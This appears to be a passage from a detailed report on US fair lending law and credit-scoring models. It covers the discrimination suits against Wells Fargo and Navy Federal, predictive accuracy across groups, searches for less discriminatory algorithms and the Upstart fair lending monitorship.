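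Eight Black and Latino applicants sued Wells Fargo on behalf of a class they expected to include at least 119,100 people. They blamed what they called the "CORE/ECS" system. Wells Fargo replied that no such single system existed. CORE was a tool that guided staff through an application. A separate "Risk Engine" assigned applicants to risk classes, and its largest component contained 14,000 rules and more than 1,300 data attributes. ECS was two scorecards that used no artificial intelligence and could be calculated by hand. Human underwriters made the final decisions.

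The plaintiffs' expert, Amanda Kurzendoerfer, used regression to control for the main underwriting factors and still found significant racial gaps in approval. The bank's expert, Marsha Courchane, largely accepted the statistics but argued that only a review of individual loan files could show whether the bank had wrongly refused anyone.

Judge Donato refused to certify the class in August 2025 because he found no class-wide evidence connecting the system to the disparity. The plaintiffs argued that Wells Fargo could not explain the disparity either, but he rejected this argument because the burden of proof was on the plaintiffs. They also said the bank had identified three possible proxies for race in its scorecard: serious negative entries on a credit report, the average age of accounts and recent credit inquiries. They did not show how much any of these contributed to the credit refusals.

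The plaintiffs' choice of classes may have weakened their case. For damages, they focused on applicants whom the bank refused after an outside automated system or one of the bank's own models had approved them. This helped show that the applicants were creditworthy, but it also suggested that something after the automated approval had caused the refusals. A stronger study might have measured the gap at each stage and recalculated the scores without the three disputed inputs. The scorecards were simple enough that recalculating the scores should have been feasible.

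The ruling did not end the individual plaintiffs' claims or decide Wells Fargo's motion for judgment without a trial. As of June 2026, it was the latest development in Law360's coverage of *In re Wells Fargo Mortgage Discrimination Litigation*.

### The suit against Navy Federal

Navy Federal, the largest American credit union, faced a similar suit in December 2023, days after CNN published an analysis of its mortgage lending. CNN found that in 2022 the credit union approved 77% of white applicants for conventional home purchase loans, 69% of Asian applicants, 56% of Hispanic applicants and 48% of Black applicants. Relative to white applicants, the adverse impact ratios are 0.90 for Asian applicants, 0.73 for Hispanic applicants and 0.62 for Black applicants. CNN acknowledged that the public data did not include credit scores, available cash or an applicant's history with the lender.

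Nine applicants alleged that a secret underwriting algorithm had caused the disparities. In May 2024 Judge Leonie Brinkema dismissed their intentional discrimination claims and struck the class allegations, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. Navy Federal Credit Union*. She let the disparate impact claims continue. CU Times' *Most Claims Against Navy Federal’s Racial Mortgage Approval Disparities Are Dismissed* (2024) quotes her reasoning that the applicants had shown a statistical disparity and alleged that the algorithm and underwriting process caused it. This was a much lower standard than the Wells Fargo plaintiffs faced, because at this stage a court considers only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim.

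After the plaintiffs amended their complaint, Navy Federal Credit Union again moved to dismiss it. The credit union argued that it had cited ordinary credit criteria in its refusal letters, and that this made the plaintiffs' theory of a discriminatory algorithm implausible.

The Fourth Circuit ruled on the class allegations in February 2026. Navy Federal Credit Union (2026) attached the opinions to a request for more time to appeal. All three judges agreed that the plaintiffs could not seek damages as a class, because they had applied for different products in different states, with different results. But the court revived their request for a class-wide injunction by two to one. Judge Toby Heytens wrote that the complaint raised questions that would have the same answer for every class member, including whether Navy Federal ran every application through one algorithm, whether that algorithm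 caused the disparities, and whether some interest justified its use.

Judge Julius Richardson dissented, arguing that the results varied too much to come from one uniform practice. Navy Federal approved 72% of Black applicants for mortgages backed by the Department of Veterans Affairs, but only 48% of Black applicants for conventional mortgages. Across the credit union industry, Asian applicants for one type of refinancing were 1.5 times as likely as white applicants to be refused, yet those approved paid lower rates than comparable white borrowers. Richardson also doubted that the same process would determine both whether applicants got a loan and how long they waited for a decision.

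The point about waiting times is persuasive, but the approval rates are weaker evidence. One algorithm can produce different approval rates for two products if the lender sets different cutoffs or the government guarantees one of the products. The industry-wide figures also combine many lenders' decisions, so they cannot show how Navy Federal's system works.

The appeal did not address the merits. Navy Federal planned to ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling, and the chief justice extended its deadline to June 9, 2026 (U.S. Supreme Court, *Navy Federal Credit Union, Applicant v. Laquita Oliver, et al*, 2026).

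### Is a whole algorithm one practice?

A scorecard that awards every applicant points from the same table closely resembles the aptitude tests in *Griggs*. The Supreme Court indicated in *Dukes* that people who took the same biased test could bring a class action, and both Heytens and Richardson accepted this. They disagreed about whether the complaint against Navy Federal described anything comparable. Heytens's answer was provisional because the plaintiffs had not yet had a chance to obtain evidence about the algorithm.

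Since 1991, employment law has normally required workers to identify the particular requirement that caused a disparity, but they can challenge the whole decision process if they show that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. The lending statutes contain no such exception, although its reasoning suits a machine-learning model whose inputs interact. The lender adopts the model as a whole, and an applicant may be unable to attribute a refusal to any single input. In Wells Fargo's system, by contrast, a plaintiff could have examined many of the rules separately, such as a minimum credit score of 700 for certain large loans.

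Human involvement makes it harder to prove that a model caused a disparity between groups. If a lender follows its model automatically, the model clearly caused the refusals. If an underwriter has the final say, the lender can attribute the disparity to individual judgements, even if the underwriter almost always follows the score. A plaintiff would then need to compare the model's recommendations with the final decisions.

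Courts have said much less about whether a lender's model is justified. Gano found that by 2017 no court had decided the merits of a lending case based only on disparate impact. A Brooklyn jury found against Emigrant Mortgage in 2016, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025. But those plaintiffs also alleged intentional discrimination, and the case concerned high-cost refinancing rather than automated scoring. The class rulings on Wells Fargo and Navy Federal did not settle whether either lender's system was lawful, so they give other lenders little guidance on how well a model must predict default to justify a ratio such as 0.62.

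## The duty to predict repayment accurately

Lenders would try to predict repayment even if no law required it, because they lose money when they cannot tell who will repay. American law adds to this incentive through bank supervision and rules on affordability and credit reports. Lenders also use accuracy in disparate impact cases to justify a gap in outcomes between groups.

### Rules that favour accuracy

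On 17 April 2026 the three main bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing models. The new text, which the Federal Reserve published as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes how banks should test a model on data its developers did not use, compare its predictions with what happened, and watch for deterioration as customers or markets change. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get the model changed. Banks should also validate the models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

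The guidance is not binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models, which would include a typical machine-learning credit model. On the same day, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

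The regulators define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and the guidance does not mention discrimination. A bank could follow all of the guidance by testing its model on the portfolio as a whole, without checking whether the model works equally well for men and women.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires mortgage lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith determination, from verified information, that the borrower can repay. Card issuers must consider whether a customer can afford the required payments. Caro, Gillis and Nelson point out in *Modernizing Fair Lending* (2024) that a lender would break such rules if it equalised approval rates by approving people at random. These rules restrict whom a lender may approve, but a lender does not violate them by refusing people who can repay.

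The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to take reasonable steps to ensure the "maximum possible accuracy" of the data in their reports. Caro and colleagues write that courts have not extended this duty to credit scores, because they regard a score as an opinion about probability, which cannot be true or false. However, the two decisions the paper cites concerned ratings of bonds and other securities, so they apply to consumer scores only by analogy. If the analogy holds, a bureau may have to remove a debt that belongs to someone else, but the Act does not require anyone to calculate the score with a good formula.

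### Prediction as a justification

A lender defending a disparity usually argues that it is justified because it results from a model that predicts default, and lending requires such predictions. This argument is plausible, but its strength depends on what the model predicts and how accurately it does so.

Courts and regulators have described what lenders must show in different ways. In *Cherry v. Amoco Oil*, a 1980 case about scoring postcodes, the court said that a disputed criterion had to make the credit system "more predictive than it would be otherwise". The plaintiff lacked the data to prove a disparity, so the lender never had to meet this standard. A 1997 decision required a "manifest relationship" to creditworthiness. HUD's housing rule, which the department proposes to delete, requires the practice to be necessary for a "substantial" interest but does not define the word.

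The wording matters when an input improves prediction only slightly. Suppose dropping one input leads the lender in the two-group example to approve 30 more members of group B and 30 fewer of group A. The adverse impact ratio rises from 0.78 to 0.86, and defaults among the 1,280 borrowers rise from 64 to 66. If each loan is for $10,000 and a defaulter repays nothing, the input saved the lender $20,000 on $12.8 million of lending. That saving is enough under the wording in *Cherry*, where any improvement counts, but whether it is "substantial" is debatable.

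The lender might also be unable to prove that the saving is real. With 1,280 loans and a default rate of 5%, the number of defaults typically varies by about eight in either direction by chance. A national bank with millions of loans could easily detect the same improvement, but it would save no more per loan.

Whether the lender must justify each input or only the whole model probably depends on what the plaintiff has challenged, since the first step of the test is to identify a practice. If lenders only ever had to justify the whole model, they could keep an input that widened the gap and predicted nothing, as long as the other inputs predicted repayment well. But testing inputs one at a time can make useful ones look unnecessary. Income and occupation, for example, may carry much of the same information, so that removing either barely affects accuracy while removing both reduces it substantially.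 Lenders can avoid this problem by testing related inputs together.

A credit score can also give too much weight to an input that does predict repayment. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a widely used score with their own machine-learning model, using credit files from a panel of one million American households. The length of a person's credit history explained 8% of the variation in their model's rankings, against 15% for the conventional score. The 15% figure comes from the industry's marketing material, so the comparison is rough. If the conventional score does give too much weight to the length of credit history, it lowers the scores of young and minority borrowers, who often have short histories, by more than accurate prediction can justify.

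### Default or profit

Lenders ultimately want profit, and a model trained to predict profit can differ from one trained to predict default. In the earlier arithmetic, the break-even rate was 5.3% for applicants with a 95% chance of repaying. With a profit model, a lender might charge one of two such applicants 9% because the model predicts that this person is unlikely to compare offers.

Coots and colleagues write that creditworthiness is the only business objective courts have accepted as a justification for lending disparities. In *Miller v. Countrywide Bank* (2008), a federal court in Massachusetts rejected the argument that "market forces" explained why Black borrowers paid more. Coots and colleagues expect the same principle to apply to prices set by algorithms, but in late 2025 they knew of no case that had tested it.

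The law leaves some room for business costs. Regulation B's definition of a sound scoring system mentions operating expenses as well as bad debts, and Caro and colleagues cite a 1994 policy statement that seems to allow some appeals to profitability if the benefit is "manifest" rather than speculative. The size of a loss is a good candidate for a cost that lenders may consider. A borrower who defaults with $9,000 outstanding on a $10,000 loan costs the lender far more than one who defaults with $1,000 outstanding, but a simple model of default treats them alike. The platform that Coots and colleagues audited based its target returns on the share of principal it expected to lose. Expected loss is much closer to creditworthiness than a prediction of who will tolerate a high price.

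"Default" may also refer to a different debt from the loan the applicant is seeking. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. Young adults' serious delinquencies were most often on phone, television and utility bills, followed by medical bills, and much less often on loans or credit cards. A mortgage lender that relies on a general credit score should therefore have evidence that the score predicts missed mortgage payments. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) provides such evidence, having found that among people with mortgages, default on other loans was highly correlated with mortgage default.

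### Accuracy within each group

Analysts often summarise a model's accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who repays has a better score than a randomly chosen borrower who defaults. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not show whether people with a predicted risk of 10% default 10% of the time. The lender has to check this match between predicted and actual default rates, called calibration, separately for each group.

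The following figures, again invented, are for a model that sorts 200 people from each group into two risk classes.

| Predicted risk of default | Defaults in group A | Defaults in group B | Defaults in both groups |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 8 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 20 of 200 |
| 30% | 26 of 100 | 34 of 100 | 60 of 200 |

The predictions are exactly right for the pool as a whole, but the model overstates the risk in group A and understates it in group B. The AUC is about 0.66 in the pool and in each group, so it cannot be used to detect these errors.

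Coots and colleagues rebuilt the lending platform's risk model from the same inputs. Their model had an AUC of 0.665, but it understated Black borrowers' risk of default and slightly overstated women's. When they added estimates of each borrower's race and gender, the predictions matched the default rates in every group, while the AUC rose only to 0.667. Approval rates fell by three percentage points for Black applicants and rose by 1.5 points for women. An input that barely changes the AUC can therefore still change who gets a loan, which is a reason not to judge its value by AUC alone.

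Bakker and colleagues found a larger gap in VantageScore 4.0. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people became seriously delinquent in the next four years, compared with 47% of white people and 39% of Asian people. VantageScore had found no racial bias in its own 2022 study, but it inferred race from postcodes. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and attributed most of the difference between the two studies to the postcode method.

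On average, then, the score understates the risk of Black borrowers. It may still serve reliable Black borrowers poorly, since the same researchers found that racial gaps in scores remained after they controlled for whether people later fell behind on payments.

Caro and colleagues use an extreme case to show why group averages are not enough. In their example, a lender scores one group accurately, flips a coin for each member of another, and approves half of each group. The adverse impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, but half the people in the second group who would have repaid are denied credit. Caro and colleagues call this difference in accuracy "differential validity". They argue that it conflicts with Congress's stated aim of making credit "equally available to all credit-worthy customers".

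Regulators and courts have mostly compared approval rates and prices rather than predictive accuracy. One exception was the CFPB's 2020 no-action letter to Upstart, which required the online lender to test its model's predictive accuracy by group. A plaintiff could still use evidence of unequal accuracy to challenge a lender's business justification for its model, since a model that predicts well for most applicants may predict poorly for the group it refuses more often.

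### Thinner files and noisier scores

The best-known evidence that credit scores are less accurate for some groups comes from Blattner and Nelson. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0 predicted default among mortgage applicants, using TransUnion credit records for 50 million people from 2009 to 2017, merged with property and marketing data. The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

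The two economists then tested whether the model or the data caused the accuracy gap. They trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, first with everyone together, then separately for each group, and then with the groups weighted equally. None of these models narrowed the gap much. Differences in applicants' credit files explained about half of it. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts, compared with 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and the share of minority applicants with only one or two accounts was roughly double that of other applicants. Scores were also less accurate for people who had defaulted before. The rest of the gap was concentrated among people with no past defaults, possibly because less stable incomes made their first default harder to predict.

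In a simulated mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone cut disparities in approval rates by about half. That estimate depends on how the simulation models lenders' decisions, but it suggests that lenders refused many applicants because they had poor information about them, rather than because the applicants had poor credit.

Albanesi and Vamossy are more optimistic about better models. Using only information already in credit files, their model had an average AUC of about 0.91, against 0.85 for the conventional score, and the gains were largest for young, low-income and minority borrowers. Blattner and Nelson's machine-learning models did about as well as the commercial score. Their study covered only mortgage applicants, while Albanesi and Vamossy's covered people with credit files in general. Albanesi and Vamossy had postcodes but no individual records of race, so their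 result for minorities is less reliable than their results for age and income.

The disagreement matters for the business justification. If the data are the problem, a lender can reasonably say that no available model would do much better, but this defence is weaker if better modelling of the same files would help.

Bakker and colleagues' findings partly support the concern about thin files. VantageScore's errors in predicting group differences were largest for people in their early to mid twenties, whose credit histories are short. But about 91% of Americans had a credit report by age 30, with little difference by race, and the gaps in scores arose mainly from missed payments rather than a lack of credit files. Bakker and colleagues also note that a 2024 version of Blattner and Nelson's study found no miscalibration among mortgage applicants, whereas they found miscalibration in the wider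 population.

In 2015, the CFPB estimated that 11% of adults had no credit record in 2010. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025) lowered this to 5.8%, because the original data left out records that contained only deferred student loans, collections or closed accounts. By 2020, the share had fallen to 2.7%, or 7 million people. A further 9.8% had a record too sparse or too old for a common scoring model to use.

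### The missing outcomes

All these measures of accuracy require knowing who repaid, and a lender finds this out only for the people it approved. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Credit analysts use methods called reject inference to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid. In the two-group example, the lender would see that 5% of its borrowers in each group defaulted (36 of 720 and 28 of 560). It might conclude that the groups were equally risky, although 10% of all applicants in group A and 30% in group B would have defaulted if approved.

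The problem also complicates the lender's defence in court. The lender wants to justify its cutoff by showing that people who score below it default more often, but it may never have lent to any of them. It can extrapolate from borrowers just above the cutoff, or use loans from a time when the cutoff was lower. It may also have made exceptions for some low-scoring applicants, but they probably had other strengths that persuaded a loan officer.

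Blattner and Nelson used two methods to estimate how applicants who did not get a mortgage would have repaid one. First, they checked whether these applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home equity line within two years. More than 90% of applicants had some other loan or card to check, but a person who keeps up with a car loan might still have struggled with a mortgage. Second, they looked at the extra borrowers banks approved just before examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages banks to serve their local communities. Banks lend more freely at those times, so these borrowers show how people near the cutoff repay.

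A lender can also collect the missing data itself. In an article from Stanford's business school, Blattner suggests approving some people with relatively low scores to see who repays. This could be expensive. If the lender in the example approved 50 of group B's 440 refused applicants at random, it could expect about 19 to repay and 31 to default. Choosing people just below the cutoff would probably cost less, but the lender would learn little about applicants with much lower scores. Borrowers who defaulted would also bear part of the cost. A mortgage lender could not include anyone who failed the ability-to-repay test.

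## The search for a less discriminatory model

The third step of a disparate impact case depends on whether there is a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a different model or policy that serves the lender's need about as well with a smaller disparity. Lawyers disagree about how closely the alternative must match the performance of the lender's model and whether the lender should have to look for one before anyone sues.

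### Why many models predict equally well

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that changing a model to narrow a disparity does not have to reduce its accuracy. People who discuss fairness in lending often assume that it must, because they think there is only one best model for the data. The paper's argument relies on model multiplicity, which means that many models usually predict about equally well but approve different people. In the paper's simplest illustration, a model misjudges one applicant out of ten. Ten different models could have the same error rate, each misjudging a different person.

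In the two-group example, the lender's model makes 448 mistakes. It refuses 384 people who would repay and approves 64 who would default. Suppose another model approves 16 creditworthy members of group B whom the first model refused, and refuses 16 creditworthy members of group A whom the first model approved. The second model makes the same number of each kind of mistake, and the lender still issues 1,280 loans with 64 defaults. But the adverse impact ratio rises from 0.78 to 0.82 (576 / 704). The lender is no worse off, but 16 people in group A lose loans they would have repaid.

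With unlimited data, only one model would be best, but lenders have limited data. They also choose which inputs to use, how to fill in missing values and how to set up the training. Different choices produce different models of similar quality. Two models rarely have exactly the same accuracy, so developers treat them as equivalent if the difference is less than a chosen tolerance.

Black and colleagues conclude that a less discriminatory model "almost always" exists when the current model has a disparity. They concede that the improvement may be small, since an accurate model makes few mistakes to redistribute. Some of their evidence comes from outside lending, including an experiment on a criminal risk score in which some models within 1% of the original's accuracy reduced racial disparities by more than 10%.

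### How lenders search

The traditional method is to remove inputs one at a time. The analyst records the current model's accuracy and adverse impact ratio, drops one input, retrains the model and records both figures again. After repeating this for every input, the analyst can see which ones widen the disparity without adding much accuracy, and can drop or replace them.

The civil rights law firm Relman Colfax warned in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) that this method can miss inputs that cause a disparity only in combination. Testing every combination is rarely feasible, because even 20 inputs can be combined in more than a million ways. Analysts therefore use optimisation software that concentrates on promising combinations.

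A lender can also reweight its data, changing how much each past borrower counts in training. In the example, 80% of all applicants would repay. If repayment were unrelated to group, each group would have 800 people who repay and 200 who default. The analyst divides these expected numbers by the actual ones to get the weights:

- Group A: 800 / 900 = 0.89 for each person who repays, and 200 / 100 = 2 for each who defaults.
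- Group B: 800 / 700 = 1.14 for each person who repays, and 200 / 300 = 0.67 for each who defaults.

In the weighted data, both groups have a repayment rate of 80%. The earlier 12-point gap between the northern and southern postcodes also disappears, so the model no longer has a basis for scoring southerners lower. But the weighted data understate group B's risk and overstate group A's, and the model's predictions may do the same.

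Another method adds a disparity penalty to the training. An ordinary model minimises its prediction error, while a penalised model minimises

error + λ × disparity,

where the developer chooses λ, the weight on the disparity. Suppose one model has an error rate of 22.4% and a 16-point gap in approval rates, and a second has an error rate of 22.6% and a 12-point gap. With λ at 0.01, the first model has the lower total, 0.2256 against 0.2272. With λ at 0.1, the second does, 0.238 against 0.240.

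The developer can try several values of λ and compare the results. Training with a penalty usually requires data on protected characteristics, which raises the separate legal question of whether the lender is using race or sex to build its model. Black and colleagues prefer to use such data only to compare finished models.

The broadest method is to generate many candidate models by varying the inputs, the settings and the treatment of missing data. The developer discards those that fall outside the tolerance for accuracy and picks the one with the smallest disparity from the rest. Some of the firms in Black and colleagues' 2026 interview study build thousands of candidates and accept a 1–2% loss of performance. The developer can also change what the model predicts. In research using American tax data, disparities fell when models predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of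 whether a taxpayer had committed fraud.

Choosing the best of thousands of candidate models tends to favour those that scored well partly by chance. Suppose a candidate approves 60 members of group B whom the current model refuses, and refuses 44 whom the current model approves. The net gain is 16 approvals, but with 104 changed decisions, chance typically moves the net figure by about ten. The developer therefore needs to check the improvement on applicants whose data was not used to train or choose the model.

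### What counts as equally effective

Suppose the lender finds a model that approves 16 more members of group B, 12 of whom would repay, and leaves the results for group A unchanged. The lender would use this model for every applicant, rather than lowering the cutoff for group B alone. The figures in the table are based on $10,000 loans at 10% interest, with defaulters repaying nothing. Precision is the share of approved applicants who repay.

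| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Precision in group B | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| Defaults among all borrowers | 64 of 1,280 | 68 of 1,296 |
| Correct decisions | 1,552 of 2,000 | 1,560 of 2,000 |
| Profit before other costs | $576,000 | $548,000 |

The alternative model makes more correct decisions because it approves 12 more applicants who would repay and only four more who would default. But each default costs the lender ten times what it earns on a repaid loan, so the lender's profit falls by about 5%. To break even on the 16 extra borrowers, the lender would have to charge them about 33% interest.

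American law is unclear on whether this alternative is good enough. Agencies have variously required an alternative to be "equally effective" or "approximately equally effective", or to serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect. HUD declined to require equal effectiveness in its 2013 housing rule, partly because many housing practices are hard to measure. Some courts use the phrase "equally effective" but do not take it to mean identical. In enforcement actions against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota over dealers' markups on car loans, the CFPB proposed alternatives that would have reduced the lenders' interest revenue.

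*Algorithmic UDAP*, a 2025 paper on consumer protection law, describes three recurring thresholds in practice. Lenders accept an alternative if it is within one or two percentage points of the current model, if it falls within the current model's margin of error, or if it outperforms the lender's previous model. The alternative in the example passes the first two tests on precision, because precision in group B falls by 0.6 points and its standard error, with 560 loans, is about 0.9 points. If the lender measured profit instead and allowed a loss of 2%, the alternative would fail.

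A lender could therefore rule out most alternatives by choosing a demanding measure of performance. Black and colleagues want courts to make lenders justify the measure. Expected losses seem easier for a lender to defend as a measure than the share of correct decisions, which gives a lost customer the same weight as a defaulted loan.

Caro and Nelson (2024), in *The Arity of Disparity*, object that the usual search considers only approval rates. In the example, the alternative raises the approval rate among people who would repay from 76% to 77.7% in group B and leaves it at 76% in group A, so narrowing the gap in overall approvals opens a small gap among creditworthy applicants. Caro and Nelson would limit the two kinds of disparity together and set the limit according to the model's overall performance. A lender that stayed within the limit would have met its duty to adopt an alternative.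 This would give lenders more certainty but require them to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid.

### The argument for a duty to search

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that lenders should have to search before they use a model that causes a disparity. Their argument has four premises:

1. If a model causes a disparity, an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity almost always exists.
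2. Developers who look only at accuracy are unlikely to find it.
3. A model is not necessary to the lender's business if reasonable effort would uncover an equally accurate and less discriminatory one.
4. Lenders can search more easily than plaintiffs, who lack the data and the model, because lenders already compare many versions during development.

They conclude that a lender should have to show, as part of its business justification, that it made a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model. If the lender found one and rejected it, the lender would have to explain why. The plaintiff could still win by identifying an alternative that the lender had missed. As of 2024, no court had decided whether such a duty exists.

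The first premise depends heavily on the tolerance. Relman Colfax, which tests models for lenders, found that less discriminatory alternatives often perform somewhat worse on the lender's chosen measure, because developers optimised the original model for it. Many of these alternatives may still be close enough to count as equivalent. But if the law required an alternative to perform at least as well as the original, a lender could search diligently and rarely have to change its model.

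Others object that a duty to search would make lenders prove a negative, that no less discriminatory model exists. HUD gave this reason in 2013 when it left plaintiffs to prove that an alternative exists. The Supreme Court had also described showing an alternative as the worker's task in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*, a 1975 employment case. Black and colleagues reply that the Court did not expressly reject an earlier line of cases, beginning with *Robinson v. Lorillard* in 1971, that required employers to show there was no acceptable alternative. Under the 1978 guidelines that set out the four-fifths rule, employers were also expected to make a reasonable search for alternatives.

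The best reply from supporters of a duty to search is that lenders can show reasonable effort much more easily than they can prove that no alternative exists. This answers the practical complaint, but the duty would still shift some of the burden from plaintiffs to lenders. Black and colleagues accept that HUD would probably have had to amend its rule to allow this, and HUD has since proposed deleting the rule.

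Adding a disparity measure to the software that already tunes a model's settings is cheap, but collecting new data can be expensive. Black and colleagues would expect lenders to make any change that pays for itself, to follow proven industry practice, and to spend more when the disparity is larger. They would not let a lender cite the money it had already spent on its current model. A small bank that buys its scores may be unable to retrain the model, so a reasonable search might mean comparing scores from different vendors.

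### When to stop, and what a search can prove

A lender could keep building models indefinitely, so a duty to search needs a stopping rule. Black and colleagues ask only that lenders document why they stopped. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) propose a more precise rule in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. They treat the search as an optimal stopping problem, in which the developer keeps retraining the model until there is good evidence that further attempts are unlikely to bring a meaningful improvement. They tested the approach on credit and housing data.

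If 1% of retrained models were meaningfully less discriminatory, the chance of finding none in 300 independent attempts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A lender that finds none in 300 attempts can therefore be fairly confident that such models make up less than 1% of those its procedure produces. But if the lender changed only the random numbers used in training, it would learn nothing about models with different inputs.

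For simple models, a search can sometimes establish whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. In 2024 Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun proposed a method for linear models, which include points-based scorecards. It either finds a less discriminatory model that meets the lender's performance requirements or certifies that none exists. The certificate applies only to linear models and the data they were tested on. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) uses mortgage lending to illustrate a broader search that compares different types of model.

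In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas doubt that numbers alone can define a less discriminatory alternative, and argue that the definition must include a standard of reasonableness. For example, once a lender knows which of last year's applicants repaid, anyone can write a rule that approves exactly those people. The rule would beat the lender's model on last year's records but would be useless for new applicants. The researchers also identify limits on how efficiently a firm can search for an alternative, but consider these limits weak.

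A regulator checking a lender's claim also has only a finite sample of applicants. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test for this situation, which checks whether the data contradict the hypothesis that no alternative exists. An alternative must be at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects. A small sample may not reveal an alternative that exists, so passing the test does not prove that there is none.

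### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public account of a search concerns Upstart, an online platform that uses machine learning to assess personal loans for banks and investors. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, criticised Upstart's use of information about applicants' education. It argued that graduates of historically Black colleges and colleges serving Hispanic students paid more for loans than similar borrowers from other colleges. Upstart disputed this.

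On 1 December 2020 Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Under the agreement (NAACP LDF, 2020), the firm was to find out whether the model harmed any protected group and, if so, whether alternatives existed that maintained its "predictiveness". The CFPB's 2020 no-action letter also required Upstart to research less discriminatory models.

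Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the income figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group had the same average as other colleges.

The monitor then compared outcomes without controlling for credit factors, because those factors might be replaceable. It looked for alternatives if a disparity was statistically significant and either the group's adverse impact ratio was below 0.90 or the standardised mean difference in interest rates was above 0.30. Only Black applicants' approval rates met these conditions. Smaller price disparities affected Black, Hispanic and female applicants. The monitor found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, but it could not rule out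 proxies that the model formed by combining inputs.

The monitor searched for alternatives by trying combinations of Upstart's existing inputs and adjusting the model's settings. It would not recommend a model that performed meaningfully worse or created a significant new disparity for another group. A model that raised Black applicants' ratio from 0.68 to 0.88 while lowering women's from 0.99 to 0.98 would have been acceptable, because women's ratio would have stayed well above 0.90.

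The monitor measured performance with a confidential "Error Metric" for predictions of default and early repayment. Upstart calculated it by training the model on part of its data, testing it on the rest, repeating this with different parts and averaging the results. The monitor estimated the average's standard error at 10 points. It presumed that an alternative was good enough if its average error was no more than 10 points higher than the current model's.

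Relman Colfax's third report (2022) concentrated on two candidates.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Increase in Error Metric | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in number of loans accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models improved the ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants, and Model 4 brought every group to at least 0.90. The monitor rejected Model 4 because its error was too high, but considered Model 2 to be probably a less discriminatory alternative. Model 2 identified defaulters as well as the current model did, so its extra error seemed to come mainly from its predictions of early repayment.

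The profit figures assume that the current model's predictions were exactly right, although the monitor believed the model overestimated defaults. They also show a conflict of interest. Upstart would have earned more in fees from the extra loans, while the lenders and investors would have borne the losses and might have taken their money elsewhere.

Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished, so the monitor could not recommend adopting Model 2. It recommended that Upstart apply the same method to future versions, including the 10-point range or its equivalent.

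Upstart objected to the range, arguing that it would reduce accuracy too much. The company preferred to test both models on the same samples and measure the difference on each. Suppose the current model's errors on five samples are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and the alternative's error is 5 points higher on each. The current model's average has a standard error of about 7, so the alternative would be acceptable under the monitor's approach. But the alternative did worse on every sample, so it is almost certainly less accurate.

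Upstart's comparison is better for deciding which model is more accurate, but the monitor wanted to know whether the difference was large enough to matter to the business. In one experiment, it trained a current model and an alternative on older loans. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. This suggests that differences measured during development can shrink in use. However, the monitor had used later loans, including those from 2019, to choose which inputs to remove, so the experiment was not an independent test of future performance.

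The monitor's range is also an imperfect measure of commercial importance. It narrows when a lender tests on more samples, even though the financial effect of a given error stays the same. With the 15 samples Upstart normally used, the range would have been about 5 points, and Model 2 would have barely qualified. Upstart typically wanted an improvement of at least 1 point before it replaced a model, which suggests it would not have considered a loss of 4.8 points trivial.

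According to Relman Colfax's final report (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold. Upstart also developed its own search method, in which a second model detects disparities and feeds this information back into training. It planned to use this method mainly when a group's ratio fell below 0.80, citing the cost. Upstart said the method could substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not verify this. Upstart also proposed a special purpose credit program with lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, identified by neighbourhood. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse it.

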